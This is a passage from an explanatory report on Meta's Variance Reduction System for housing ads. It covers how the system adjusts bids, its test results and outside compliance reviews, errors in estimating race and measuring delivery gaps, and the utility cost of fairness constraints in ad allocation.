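When the vote favours an upward adjustment, the system multiplies the advertiser's part of the ad's total value:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate × VRS multiplier + ad quality score

In the earlier auction, the landlord bid $5 per click and had a 1% chance of getting one, so the bid was worth 5 cents per showing. The furniture shop's bid was worth 6 cents. Suppose each ad also has a quality score of 1 cent, which brings the totals to 6 and 7 cents, and a cinema is third with a total of 4 cents. Without the VRS, the shop wins.

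The user is a Black woman, and the landlord's ad has so far under-served women, Black users and Hispanic users. The system doesn't look up her sex or race, but from her embedding the gender controller gives her a score of 0.6 and the race controller gives her 0.2. Both scores are positive, so the bid goes up. The multiplier that the landlord needs to draw level with the shop is:

(highest total in the auction − landlord's quality score) ÷ value of the landlord's bid = (7 − 1) ÷ 5 = 1.2

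The VRS uses one fixed upward multiplier for all housing ads rather than calculating the multiplier each ad needs in each auction. Meta sets it at the 40th percentile of the multipliers that housing ads would have needed to win past auctions, so an ad that is adjusted upward wins about 40% of the time. If the fixed multiplier is 1.3, the landlord's total rises to 5 × 1.3 + 1 = 7.5 cents and the ad wins. Against a rival with a total of 9 cents, the landlord would have needed a multiplier of 1.6, so the ad would have lost.

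The next user is a white man in an auction with the same three ads. Both controllers give him a negative score. In the simpler version of the VRS, the multiplier stays at 1 and the landlord's total stays at 6 cents. The landlord's ad loses to the furniture shop's here, but it would still win auctions where the other ads had lower totals, and each time it was shown to a user like him, the gap would widen.

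The other version replaces "no adjustment" with a downward adjustment. With a multiplier of 0.5, the landlord's total falls to 5 × 0.5 + 1 = 3.5 cents, less than the cinema's. Meta sets the downward multiplier to move a housing ad to the bottom of the auction about 85% of the time. Downward adjustments are therefore far more likely to have their full effect than upward ones.

The replacement also seems to apply to tied votes. Timmaraju and colleagues call the tie rule conservative because it leaves the bid unchanged. If every "no adjustment" becomes a downward adjustment, a tie lowers the bid instead. The Black man in the earlier example would then be less likely to see the ad than without the VRS, even though the ad has under-served Black users.

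### What Meta's own test found

Meta tested both versions on its live ad system for two weeks and published the results in 2023. It randomly assigned equal numbers of ad segments to each version and to a control group without the VRS. It judged each version by how much the share of ads with a shuffle distance above 10% fell relative to the control group. The table compares the live results with those from the simulator.

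| Fall in the share of ads above 10% | Gender, live | Gender, simulated | Estimated race, live | Estimated race, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward adjustments only | 53.77% | 84.08% | 30.45% | 50.79% |
| Upward and downward adjustments | 76.36% | 92.25% | 53.95% | 67.68% |

These are relative reductions. If 20% of the ads in the control group had been above the threshold for gender, 4.7% would have been above it with both kinds of adjustment. For race, 20% would have fallen to 9.2%. Timmaraju and colleagues do not give the control group's figures, so readers cannot convert the results into coverage.

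Random assignment makes it likely that the VRS caused the reductions. The live results were weaker than the simulated ones, which Timmaraju and colleagues attribute to the demands of running the system in production and to a simulator that only approximates real auctions. Most of the improvement came in the first few days and levelled off after about two weeks. The reductions were smaller for race than for gender in every comparison. The race controller must balance four groups using estimates of race, and the difficulty with small groups may have contributed.

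The test measured only the quantity that Meta had built the system to reduce. Timmaraju and colleagues do not report what happened to advertisers' costs or to the number of people who saw each ad. They consider the version with both adjustments promising but do not say which version Meta deployed.

### What the outside reviewer can check

Under the settlement, Meta had to report its coverage every four months, and an independent reviewer had to verify it. Meta proposed Guidehouse, the Justice Department consented, and Meta pays the firm's fees. The reviewer could not be a firm that either side had already hired in the matter. If Meta missed its targets, it had to explain why and describe a remedy. After two misses in a row, the government could start a dispute process that might end in court.

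Guidehouse checks Meta's figures in two ways. First, it recalculates the shuffle distances and coverage from the total eligible and actual impressions that Meta supplies for each group on each housing ad. Its results for May to August 2024 matched Meta's on all eight targets, and Meta had exceeded each target by 3.4 to 8 percentage points. Second, Guidehouse tests Meta's method on an artificial dataset that represents ten days of ad delivery. It found, for example, that the way Meta samples eligible users is consistent with random sampling.

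Guidehouse uses artificial data because it has no user-level data from the period under review. An exact match with Meta's results therefore shows that Meta did the final calculation correctly, but not that the totals it started from were right. The reviews also have no control group, so they can show that 93.7% of ads were within 10% for sex, but not how many would have been without the VRS.

The previous edition of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (June 2024) reports that Meta's totals left out some ads that advertisers had labelled as both housing and another category, such as employment. A software fault also made some samples of eligible users too small until mid-January 2024, and Meta omits some impressions when it lacks a user's sex or ZIP code. Guidehouse estimated the largest effect these problems could have had and concluded that Meta would still have met every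 target. The margin was narrow in one case, where 81.4% of ads with at least 300 impressions were within 10% for race, against a target of 80.1%.

Guidehouse treats a sample of 385 users as large enough to represent an ad's eligible audience, because the margin of error is then 5 percentage points. This standard looks rather loose, since half of the targets use a threshold of 5% and an error of that size could move an ad across that threshold. The 385-user minimum probably affects few ads, though. Meta normally requests samples of up to 6,000 users, nearly all samples contain at least three quarters of the number requested, and ads that run for several days have several samples.

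The first Guidehouse report, from June 2023, drew public criticism that year. Albert argued that gaps in the report made its conclusions hard to verify, in *Don't count on Meta's new AI system to solve discriminatory ads*, a guest article for the German news site netzpolitik.org. He had previously worked at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making. He quoted Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, who objected that Guidehouse had worked from spreadsheets Meta supplied. According to Gillmor, these did not show how many ads had more than 1,000 impressions or how many users' race or gender was unknown. He thought an auditor should at least document how much it could not see.

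The 2024 reviews address part of Gillmor's criticism by describing which impressions Meta omits and concluding that there were too few to change the results. His main objection remains, because the totals still come from Meta. Albert proposed that outsiders test platforms without the companies' help, through test accounts or data donated by users. Imana and colleagues have since evaluated the VRS from outside.

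Albert also questioned the design. Muhammad Ali, who had worked on the 2019 experiments with lumber and taxi ads, told him that the engineering was commendable but that the VRS was a complex fix for one narrow problem created by the design of Meta's ad system. Ali expected the VRS to be hard to extend to other countries because it estimates race from US census data. Skewed delivery also occurs outside the United States and in ads for things other than housing. When AlgorithmWatch advertised a truck-driving job on Facebook in Germany, the ad went to 4,864 men and 386 women.

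### Where the system stands in 2026

Meta soon used the VRS more widely than the settlement required. According to Austin, Meta launched it for US housing ads in January 2023 and had extended it to employment and credit ads by 26 October. Meta also planned to introduce it for housing and employment ads in Canada by the end of that month. Guidehouse's reviews cover only US housing ads, so they don't show how well the system works for the others.

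Much less information is available about the period since 2024. The Department of Justice's page on the case, last updated on 21 January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest from October 2024 and updated that December. The four-month schedule called for five more reviews before the settlement's end date, but the page is too old to show whether they took place. In July 2025, Upturn's *Minimum Standards and an Evaluation of Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025) discussed the VRS as one of Meta's recent efforts to reduce discrimination in ads for economic opportunities.

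Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have publicly confirmed whether it did, or whether Meta still runs the VRS for housing, employment or credit ads. Oversight has probably ended, since the settlement had a fixed term and an extension would have required further legal steps. Meta's developer documentation describes targeting restrictions for all three kinds of ads, such as a requirement to include all genders, but these restrict what advertisers can choose and are not evidence that the VRS still changes bids.

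If the settlement has ended, it no longer requires Meta to run the VRS for housing ads, and it never required this for employment or credit ads. The government permanently gave up its claims from before the settlement took effect, but its promise not to bring related cases under the Fair Housing Act lasted only for the settlement's term. The threat of a new lawsuit could therefore still give Meta a reason to keep the system.

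That threat now looks weaker. Less than three weeks before the settlement's end date, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion against basing liability on unequal effects alone. The opinion concerns employment law, so it does not settle what the Fair Housing Act requires. But the office argues that such liability pushes employers to take race into account, and the same argument could apply to a system with numerical targets for estimated race. If the department accepts this argument, it seems unlikely to sue a platform for abandoning such targets.

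However, besides unequal effects, the 2022 complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms used information about users' sex and race. The opinion's objection to liability for effects alone would not defeat that claim.

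## What can go wrong in measuring the gap?

To calculate a shuffle distance for race, Meta needs to know the race of the people who saw an ad. According to Guidehouse, Meta's user database doesn't contain this information. Meta estimates it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which is also common in financial services.

### How BISG estimates race

BISG begins with census figures on how many people with a given surname belong to each group. It then adjusts for where the person lives:

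weight for a group = group's share of people with the surname × group's share of the ZIP code ÷ group's share of the country

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights turns them into probabilities. The table works through an invented case.

| | Black | White | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Share of the ZIP code | 24% | 60% | 16% |
| Share of the country | 12% | 60% | 28% |
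| Weight | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Probability | 58% | 40% | 2% |

The ZIP code has twice the national share of Black residents, which raises the probability that this person is Black from 40% to 58%. The calculation assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated within each racial group.

Meta then assigns a person to a group if the probability for that group is above 50%. With this cut-off, 100 people with this surname and ZIP code all count as Black, although about 42 of them are not. If another 100 people with the same surname lived in a ZIP code whose racial makeup matched the country's, they would all count as white, although about 40 of them would be Black. Adding up the probabilities would avoid this problem for totals, giving 58 Black people among the first 100 and 40 among the second.

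Some people have no group above 50%, for example if the method gives 45% for Black, 30% for white and 25% for Hispanic. When Guidehouse tested Meta's method on about 9 million artificial users a day, practically none remained unclassified, so Meta may count such people as "Other". A higher cut-off makes the labels more accurate but leaves more people without a label. Guidehouse considers 50% reasonable because it is common practice. When it tested 60% instead, the average distance fell for ads with at least 300 impressions and rose for ads with more than 1,000.

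### How wrong labels can hide a gap

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, applied BISG with a 50% cut-off to 100,000 voters in North Carolina, where voter records include race. Of the people it labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% were from other groups. Of those it labelled white, 14% were Black and 3% were from other groups. These rates would differ in other places.

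Suppose BISG labels 1,000 of the landlord's eligible users Black and 1,000 white. In fact, half of the users labelled Black are white, and 15% of those labelled white are Black. The platform shows the ad to 8% of Black users and 12% of white users, whatever their labels.

| | Black | White | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible, by actual race | 650 | 1,350 | 32.5% |
| Saw the ad, by actual race | 52 | 162 | 24.3% |
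| Eligible, by estimated race | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Saw the ad, by estimated race | 100 | 114 | 46.7% |

The true shuffle distance is 8.2%, but the measured one is only 3.3%, so the ad seems to meet a 5% threshold that it fails. The measured rate ratio is 0.88 instead of 0.67, which is enough to pass the four-fifths rule. This happens because each labelled group contains both Black and white users, which pulls the two groups' measured rates closer together.

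Imana and colleagues studied this problem for outside auditors, who run two ads simultaneously to the same audience and compare who sees them. In their model, BISG labels half of the audience Black and half white. The platform delivers one ad evenly and shows the other less often to Black users. They prove that if the skew follows people's actual race, the difference measured with estimated race is always smaller than the real one. Wrong labels do not create a difference where there is none. With the North Carolina error rates, their formulas give a measured difference of about 2.2 percentage points when the real one is 6.5.

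A smaller difference is also harder to tell apart from chance. In simulations with an audience of 10,000 and about 650 impressions per ad, tests based on estimated race missed real differences of roughly 4 to 13 percentage points. Larger audiences and stricter cut-offs for assigning race narrowed this range. A 70% cut-off reduced the share of white people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%.

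Imana and colleagues propose a correction based on the error rates. From these rates and the number of recipients with each label, an auditor can solve for two unknowns, the overall delivery rate and the strength of the skew. The auditor can then estimate how many recipients were actually Black or white and repeat the significance test. The method doesn't need data about individuals, which platforms don't give to auditors. In the simulations, it detected skews that the uncorrected test had missed.

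Those simulations were a favourable test, since they used the same model of skew that the correction assumes. Imana and colleagues acknowledge ignoring uncertainty in the error rates. The correction also magnifies chance differences along with real ones, but the significance test treats the corrected counts as observed data. As a result, the test probably finds skew too often.

The most important assumption is that skew follows actual race. Suppose a platform shows an ad less often in mostly Black neighbourhoods, to Black and white residents alike. BISG also uses neighbourhood to estimate race, so it would count many of the white residents who missed the ad as Black. The measured gap could then be larger than the real one. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users in which estimated race sometimes understated and sometimes overstated disparities, but could still help show their direction.

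They defend the assumption for Meta by noting that its delivery decisions rely on detailed behavioural data, not BISG. This seems reasonable for ordinary delivery but less so for the VRS, whose race controller learns from rewards based on estimated race. The controller could earn those rewards by finding people BISG labels Black, including white people in Black neighbourhoods.

### Users with no label

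Google's advertising system labels users as male, female or unknown. An advertiser who corrects a skew by targeting men and women separately leaves out everyone labelled unknown. Corpus and Koenecke argue that this is a particular problem for public services, because these users are more likely to be poor or non-binary.

The state agency in Corpus and Koenecke's study wanted men and women to see its small-business ads equally often. A common proposal is to split the budget between a campaign for men and a campaign for women. Google lets advertisers target users of unknown gender only in combination with men or women. Corpus and Koenecke therefore alternated between two pairs of campaigns for six weeks in early 2025. The men's campaign included users of unknown gender in one pair, and the women's campaign included them in the other. Each gender's campaigns received half of the budget.

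The table shows men's share of impressions among users with a gender label. The original campaigns had run in 2024.

| Bidding goal | Original campaign | Split campaigns with unknown users | Split campaigns without unknown users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the ad | 55.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Further clicks on the website | 48.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% |

Corpus and Koenecke conclude that including unknown users reduces skew at a lower cost than targeting only labelled users. The evidence for less skew is weak. In the campaign that maximised clicks, men's share fell by only 0.3 percentage points, and the 99% confidence interval of 53.3% to 56.1% includes the original figure but not 50%. Leaving out unknown users had a larger effect there, but in the other campaign it turned a small skew towards women into a larger one towards men. The results being compared also come from different times of year,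 so the split may not have caused all of the changes.

When the campaigns targeted only labelled users, impressions cost more for women than for men, which helps explain why an equal budget did not produce equal delivery. Including unknown users narrowed this difference and reduced the overall cost, but that cost remained higher than in the original campaigns.

Some users' gender was unknown, so Corpus and Koenecke simulated several gender splits for them. Their estimates of skew changed little when they assumed that half of these users were men, or that the share of men was the same as among labelled users. The estimated skew increased when they assumed that 58% were men, a figure from a web-traffic company.

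They advise public advertisers to include unknown users, give new campaigns time to settle and keep adjusting the budget as costs change. They also recommend that agencies secure access to their data when they hire a marketing firm, because this agency had to make ad hoc requests to its contractor for figures. If correcting the skew online costs too much, offline outreach may work better. The landlord could not use this method in the United States because of restrictions on targeting housing ads by gender.

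### Chance in an ad with 300 impressions

Even with perfect labels, a small ad can show a gap by chance. Suppose each of the landlord's 300 impressions is equally likely to go to a woman or a man. The standard error of women's share is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 300) ≈ 2.9 percentage points

About 95% of such ads would give women between 44.3% and 55.7% of the impressions. Around 7% would have a shuffle distance above 5%, although the system has no tendency to favour either gender. With 1,000 impressions, a distance above 5% would almost never happen.

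Chance can also hide a gap. If each impression has a 56% chance of going to a man, over a third of ads with 300 impressions would still meet the 5% threshold. But if an ad is delivered with no skew, chance can only increase the distance, because the distance cannot fall below zero. With four racial groups that make up 15%, 20%, 55% and 10% of the eligible audience, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 3.6%.

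This matters when judging how the system tends to deliver ads. The 300 impressions are a complete record of this ad's delivery, so if men received 56% of them, women got less than their share, whatever the reason.

The calculation also assumes that impressions are independent, but a platform may show an ad mostly to men one morning and mostly to women the next. *Algorithm or Creative?* (Pal and Susarla, 2026) compared the simple formula with the observed variation in a Meta campaign. The actual standard errors for differences between ads in women's share of impressions were about five times as large as the formula gave. Those ads had over 33,000 impressions each, so the same factor may not apply to an ad with 300, but the real margin is probably wider than 5.7 points.

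### Noise that Meta adds to protect privacy

Meta deliberately adds a further source of error through differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about whether any one person is in the data. A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets the limit, so that adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, or about 1.1 if ε is 0.1. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. With one standard method, and one impression per person, the average error in a count is 1 ÷ ε, or ten impressions if ε is 0.1. For an ad with 300 impressions, an error of ten is more than 3 percentage points.

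Batch size also affects the error, because the VRS adds noise after each batch of impressions. If Meta processes 300 impressions in 30 batches of ten, the independent errors partly cancel out, and the typical error in the total is √30, or about 5.5, times the error in one batch. With three batches of 100, it is about 1.7 times the error in one batch.

Guidehouse measured the noise's effect on the race results by having Meta process the same artificial ads 30 times. The noise raised the average distance slightly, from 5.67% to 5.90%. But for one ad the distance ranged from 1.67% to 12.47%, so the same delivery could meet the 5% threshold or miss even the 10% one. For another ad, with a distance of about 21.7%, the effect was negligible. Noise has more influence when the real gap is small, for the same reason that chance does.

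On average, the noise made Meta's results look worse. It lowered coverage at the 5% threshold from 58.0% to 54.6%. Guidehouse expected the noise to lower coverage in Meta's real data too, or leave it unchanged, because more ads were just below each threshold than just above it.

In their evaluation of the VRS, Imana and colleagues complain that Meta disclosed neither ε nor the batch size in its public documents or to Guidehouse. If outsiders find a gap that Meta's figures do not show, Meta could attribute the difference to noise, and nobody else could check whether the noise was large enough to explain it. They also point out that noise can cause larger errors for small groups, as research on the US census has found. Imana and colleagues recommend that future settlements require someone to certify that the company has applied differential privacy correctly.

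Meta says it adds the noise to stop anyone from identifying individuals or learning their estimated race, while still allowing analysis of totals. Imana and colleagues question whether this is necessary. BISG is public, so anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can already estimate their race. The compliance data also go only to a reviewer, who is presumably under strict legal obligations. However, the counts contain information about who saw which ads, which a surname and ZIP code do not reveal, and that information may still be worth protecting.

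The case for keeping the parameters secret is much weaker. Differential privacy is designed to work even when everyone knows ε and the batch size, so publishing them would not weaken the guarantee, and it would let outsiders calculate how large a discrepancy the noise could explain. Guidehouse's test makes it unlikely that noise inflated Meta's overall coverage, but it doesn't help an outsider check a particular ad.

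### What caused the gap?

Even an accurate measurement of the gap does not show whether competition between advertisers, the platform's predictions or the ad itself caused it. An advertiser can change the wording of an ad but has little control over how the platform interprets it.

Advertisers often compare two versions of an ad in an A/B test. On a platform such as Meta, this does not isolate the effect of the wording, because the algorithm may show each version to a different audience based on its wording. Adjusting for the audience afterwards does not solve the problem, because the audience depends on which version ran.

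Pal and Susarla tried to separate the two effects with three versions of an ad on Facebook:

- The control ad had generic text.
- The second ad looked identical to users, but its metadata, which the algorithm could read, contained text aimed at women.
- The third ad had the text in its metadata and also displayed "Women applicants encouraged" to users.

Users saw the same thing in the first two ads, so any difference between them must come from the platform or from chance. The difference between the second and third is meant to show the effect of the visible text. The main, high-bid experiment lasted seven days, and each ad received over 33,000 impressions.

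| | Women's share of impressions | Change from the previous ad |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 34.49% | |
| Text in metadata only | 36.56% | +2.07 points |
| Text in metadata and visible | 35.86% | −0.68 points |

An ordinary A/B test would compare only the first and third ads and show an increase of about 1.4 points. Pal and Susarla add up the sizes of the changes, ignoring their direction, and attribute three quarters of the total to the algorithm (2.07 ÷ 2.75).

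That figure is too uncertain to rely on. The standard errors are 1.84 points for the first change and 2.12 for the second, and neither change is statistically significant. After adjustment for multiple tests, the lowest p-value is 0.48. Both changes reversed direction in a smaller experiment with low bids, to −0.83 and +4.08 points, although those ads had only about 1,600 impressions in total.

The second change is also hard to interpret. The outcome is who was shown the ad, and users' reactions can affect this only if the platform responds to them. Pal and Susarla acknowledge that the change would be zero if the algorithm had treated the second and third ads identically throughout. A real difference would therefore suggest that the algorithm had learned from users' responses, so the effect of the visible text would still depend partly on the platform.

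The design is still useful because comparing the first two ads isolates the platform's response to one piece of text. But it does not explain why women received only about a third of the control ad's impressions, even though that ad did not mention women. That share could reflect competition, predicted clicks or who was using Facebook that week.

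## Why does closing the gap cost utility, and how much does it cost in models?

Suppose ten people are eligible for an ad, five in group A and five in group B, and the platform can show it four times. The table gives the probability that each person would click.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Group B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

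The four people most likely to click are all in group A, and showing them the ad produces 0.34 expected clicks. Statistical parity requires showing the ad to two people in each group, which produces 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.30 expected clicks. The price of fairness is the share of utility lost relative to the best unconstrained allocation, which here is 0.04 ÷ 0.34, or about 12% of the clicks.

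Most of this loss comes from the last step. Moving one showing from A to B replaces a person with a probability of 0.07 with one at 0.06, which lowers utility by 0.01. Moving another replaces 0.08 with 0.05, which lowers it by 0.03. Halving the gap therefore loses only a quarter as much utility as closing it. With larger groups, each further swap also loses more utility, because the platform gives up its least promising showings in A first and takes the most promising people in B first. A target that tolerates a small gap, like Meta's 10% threshold, lets the platform avoid the swaps that lose the most utility.

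### One threshold or one for each group

The best unconstrained allocation uses a single cut-off and shows the ad to everyone whose click probability is above 0.065. Parity requires two cut-offs, such as 0.085 for A and 0.04 for B. A person in A with a probability of 0.08 then misses the ad, while a person in B with 0.05 sees it.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that this holds generally. They studied pretrial detention, where utility is the violent crime prevented minus the cost of detention. If detention costs the same for everyone, the best unconstrained rule detains every defendant whose risk is above a single threshold. The best rule that satisfies statistical parity sets a separate threshold for each group. If the rule must detain 40% of each group, for example, it does best by detaining the 40% with the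 highest risk, which amounts to a threshold within that group.

They also used the records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to estimate the loss in utility. A single threshold that detained 30% of defendants overall would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Enforcing statistical parity at the same overall rate raised estimated violent crime by 9% among released defendants. The study measures crime by rearrests, which are an imperfect record, but it shows that the loss can be sizeable with real distributions of risk.

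Parity loses no utility if the group thresholds coincide, as they do when two groups have the same distribution of click probabilities and showing the ad displaces something equally valuable in both. Groups with the same average click probability can still need different thresholds for parity. Suppose everyone in one group has a 5% chance of clicking, while in the other, half the people have a 9% chance and half have 1%. Both groups average 5%, but a threshold of 6% selects people only from the second. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider an exact match of thresholds unlikely in practice.

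Closing the gap can also leave utility unchanged when groups differ in certain ways. Donahue and Kleinberg (2019), in *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand*, study a planner who must divide a resource between regions before knowing how many people will need it. Their fairness rule is a version of equality of opportunity, in which people in need have the same chance of getting the resource wherever they live.

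Suppose the numbers of patients in two regions follow exponential distributions with means of 10 and 30, and a planner has 40 places to divide between them. The fewest places go to waste when the last place in each region is equally likely to be needed. That happens with 10 places in the first region and 30 in the second. Each region then serves about 63% of its patients, so the most efficient division is also fair. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that this holds for all exponential distributions and for the Weibull family.

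It fails in their example of two villages that share two emergency generators. In any week there is a 40% chance that two houses in the first village lose power and a 70% chance that three houses in the second do. Sending both generators to the second village helps 1.4 houses a week on average but never helps the first village. Giving each village one generator comes closest to equal chances and helps 1.1 houses a week, 21% fewer. For some other patterns of demand, exact equality can eliminate almost all of the benefit.

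### A simulated ad platform

Baumann and colleagues applied the threshold rule to a simulated ad platform. For each user, the platform either shows a job or housing ad and earns the advertiser's bid if the user clicks, or shows the best other ad, which has a fixed value. Without a fairness constraint, it shows the job or housing ad if:

click probability > value of the other ad ÷ bid

Each run had 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the researchers repeated every setting 30 times. Most simulated users had almost no chance of clicking and a few had a high one, with an average of about 4.8% for men. The other ad was worth 0.03 when shown to a man. There were four scenarios:

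- **No differences.** Men and women had the same click probabilities, and the other ad was worth the same for both.
- **Competitive spillover.** Click probabilities were the same, but the other ad was worth more when shown to women.
- **Unequal base rates.** Women's average click probability fell in steps from 4.8% to 0.5%.
- **Both.** Women's average was about 1%, and the other ad was also worth more for women.

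Fairness did not reduce utility when there were no differences between men and women. With spillover alone, it did, but by the same amount under every criterion. If men and women have identical click probabilities, a common threshold satisfies all the criteria at once.

The criteria came apart when base rates differed. At the largest difference, statistical parity cost the platform 4% of its utility, while predictive parity cost about 0.01%. Equality of opportunity was almost as cheap. The reason becomes clear from what the platform does without any constraint. The model's formulas give these figures for the same setting:

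| Without a fairness constraint | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share who see the ad | 16% | 1.7% |
| Share of would-be clickers who see it | 97% | 97% |
| Click rate among those who see it | 29% | 28% |

The unconstrained platform already almost satisfies equality of opportunity and predictive parity, so enforcing them changes very little, and men are still about nine times as likely as women to see the ad. Statistical parity requires a much larger change. The option that loses the least utility is to show the ad to roughly 13% of each group, and most of the added women have practically no chance of clicking. The click rate would then be about 34% for men and 4% for women, so enforcing statistical parity creates a large gap in predictive parity.

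The 400-fold difference in lost utility mostly reflects how little the criteria with smaller losses require in this model, so it is a weaker argument against statistical parity than it seems. The difference also depends on the shape of the simulated click probabilities. In the ten-person example, predictive parity loses more clicks than statistical parity. Nobody in B has a probability above 0.06, so the average among B's recipients cannot exceed 0.06. A's average is 0.072 even if all five members see the ad. If both groups are to receive showings, the platform can equalise the averages only by passing over some of the people in A who are most likely to click. It could, for example, choose the people with 0.09, 0.07 and 0.02 in A and the person with 0.06 in B. That gives 0.24 clicks, 29% below the best allocation.

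Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, three of the four researchers behind the simulation, had already described this effect in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022). They proved that the best rule under predictive parity can set an upper-bound threshold for one group, so that it selects the people *least* likely to respond. They call this a form of within-group unfairness.

*Beyond Distributive Justice* (Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues, 2026) extended the simulation to include whether people understand an ad, and the ranking of constraints by lost utility changed again. Equality of opportunity reduced utility the most in all of the paper's scenarios, though never by more than about 2%. Together, these results suggest that a platform would need its own click data to know which constraint reduces utility the least.

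The 4% figure is a share of what the platform earns from the slots where this one ad competes, so it can't be applied to a company's whole revenue. It also comes from an extreme case in which men are almost ten times as likely to click as women. But the cost was higher in further simulations where men clicked about 28% of the time, because parity then changed the decision for more users. Baumann and colleagues assume that the platform predicts clicks accurately and that the other ad is worth the same for everyone in a group. They note that real costs could be lower if that value varied within groups.

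### How equal rates can leave everyone without the ad

In the ten-person example so far, every showing that A lost went to B. This changes if the platform can choose how often to show the ad. Suppose the advertiser pays $1 per click, and the best other ad is worth $0.03 per slot for people in A and $0.15 for people in B, because other advertisers compete harder for B.

Without a constraint, the platform shows the ad to the four people in A whose click probability is above 0.03. Nobody in B has a probability above 0.15, so B gets no showings. If the platform must show the ad to both groups at the same rate, one showing in each group earns $0.10 + $0.06 = $0.16 but displaces other ads worth $0.18, a loss of $0.02. Two showings in each lose $0.06, and higher rates lose more, so the platform does best by showing the ad to nobody.

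Here A loses four showings and B gains none, which is levelling down. The two groups are now equal, but the shuffle distance is undefined because there are no showings to compare. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain that a system can satisfy a parity rule by improving results for the worse-off group, worsening them for the better-off group, or doing some of each. They are concerned about losses to the better-off group that do not help the other group. In the ordinary 2/2 split, by contrast, B gets the showings that A loses.

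The same thing happened in the simulation's two spillover scenarios. When the other ad was worth much more for women, the platform met the constraint by withdrawing the ad from men, while showing it to women as often as before. In the scenario with spillover alone, once the other ad was worth about 0.35 for women, the best fair policy was to show the ad to nobody. Beyond a certain point, the measured price of fairness fell as spillover grew, because it is a percentage of total value. Once nobody sees the ad, the loss from withdrawing it stops growing, but the other ads keep gaining value, so the same loss is a smaller percentage of the total.

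Baumann and colleagues then reran the simulation with the total number of impressions fixed at its unconstrained level. Without a constraint, and with large spillover, the model's formulas imply that about 90 of the 1,000 men and none of the women see the ad. With the total fixed, parity means that about 45 men and 45 women see it, so women gain the impressions that men lose. The platform loses more utility than before, and its loss now rises steadily with spillover. In effect, fixing the total shifts the loss from users to the platform.

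Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate constraint, which sets a floor for every group instead of requiring equality. The table compares the options in the ten-person example, with a floor of two showings in each group. The last column includes the earnings from other ads.

| Rule | Showings to A | Showings to B | Expected clicks | Platform's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4 | 0 | 0.34 | $1.12 |
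| Equal rates | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.90 |
| Equal rates, four showings in total | 2 | 2 | 0.30 | $0.84 |
| At least two showings in each group | 4 | 2 | 0.45 | $0.93 |

The floor gives B as much as the fixed total does, takes nothing from A and reduces the platform's utility less than either version of equal rates. But A still receives two thirds of the showings although it is half of the eligible audience. That gap is a shuffle distance of about 17%, so the ad would miss Meta's 10% threshold. A regulator who looked only at the distance would prefer the 2/2 split. The table shows that a rule aimed at the gap and a rule aimed at B's access can favour different allocations, though whether equality is worth having for its own sake is a moral question.

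Keeping an ad's total impressions constant is harder on a real platform than in a simulation, because nobody can see how many impressions the ad would have had without the constraint. A platform could estimate this by exempting a random sample of ads, much as Meta did with the control group in its 2023 test. Baumann and colleagues warn that a platform could pass its costs on to advertisers unless regulation prevented it. If each impression costs more and the landlord's budget is fixed, either the landlord or the platform would have to pay extra to keep the total constant.

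### How high the price can go

In the simulation, fairness reduced utility by a few per cent, but the loss can be much larger in theory. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) consider a fixed number of places and two groups about which the decision-maker has different amounts of information. They define the price of fairness as the best unconstrained utility divided by the best fair utility. They prove that this ratio can be unbounded for equality of opportunity, meaning that even the best fair allocation can lose almost all of the utility achievable without the constraint.

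For example, suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 people, of whom 100 would click, and the platform has 100 showings. It knows exactly who would click in A but not in B, so each showing in B has a 1% chance of a click. Giving all the showings to A produces 100 clicks. Equality of opportunity requires the platform to reach the same share of would-be clickers in each group, so it has to give B 99 showings to reach about one of them, and A only one. The total is about two clicks, a loss of 98%.

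The groups have identical base rates here. The whole loss of utility comes from the platform's lack of information about B, and better data on B would reduce it. The same problem affects max-min fairness, a rule that makes the worst-off group's result as good as possible.

Bachmat and Livni Navon suggest two alternatives that limit the loss of utility. One is adapted proportional fairness. When the groups are equally large, it maximises the product of their results, so no group gets nothing if it could have had something. In the original ten-person example, the product of the two groups' expected clicks is 0 for a 4/0 split, 0.0162 for 3/1, 0.0209 for 2/2 and 0.0140 for 1/3, so the rule gives 2/2. With two groups of equal size, it always keeps at least half of the unconstrained utility, apart from a small allowance for prediction error.

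Their other proposal, achievable equal opportunity, compares each group's result with the best it could have had if it had received all the showings. In the example with 20,000 people, A could have had 100 clicks and B only one. Splitting the showings evenly gives each group half of its own maximum, for a total of 50.5 clicks. With *m* groups, this rule keeps at least 1/*m* of the utility, so it would guarantee only a quarter for Meta's four racial categories.

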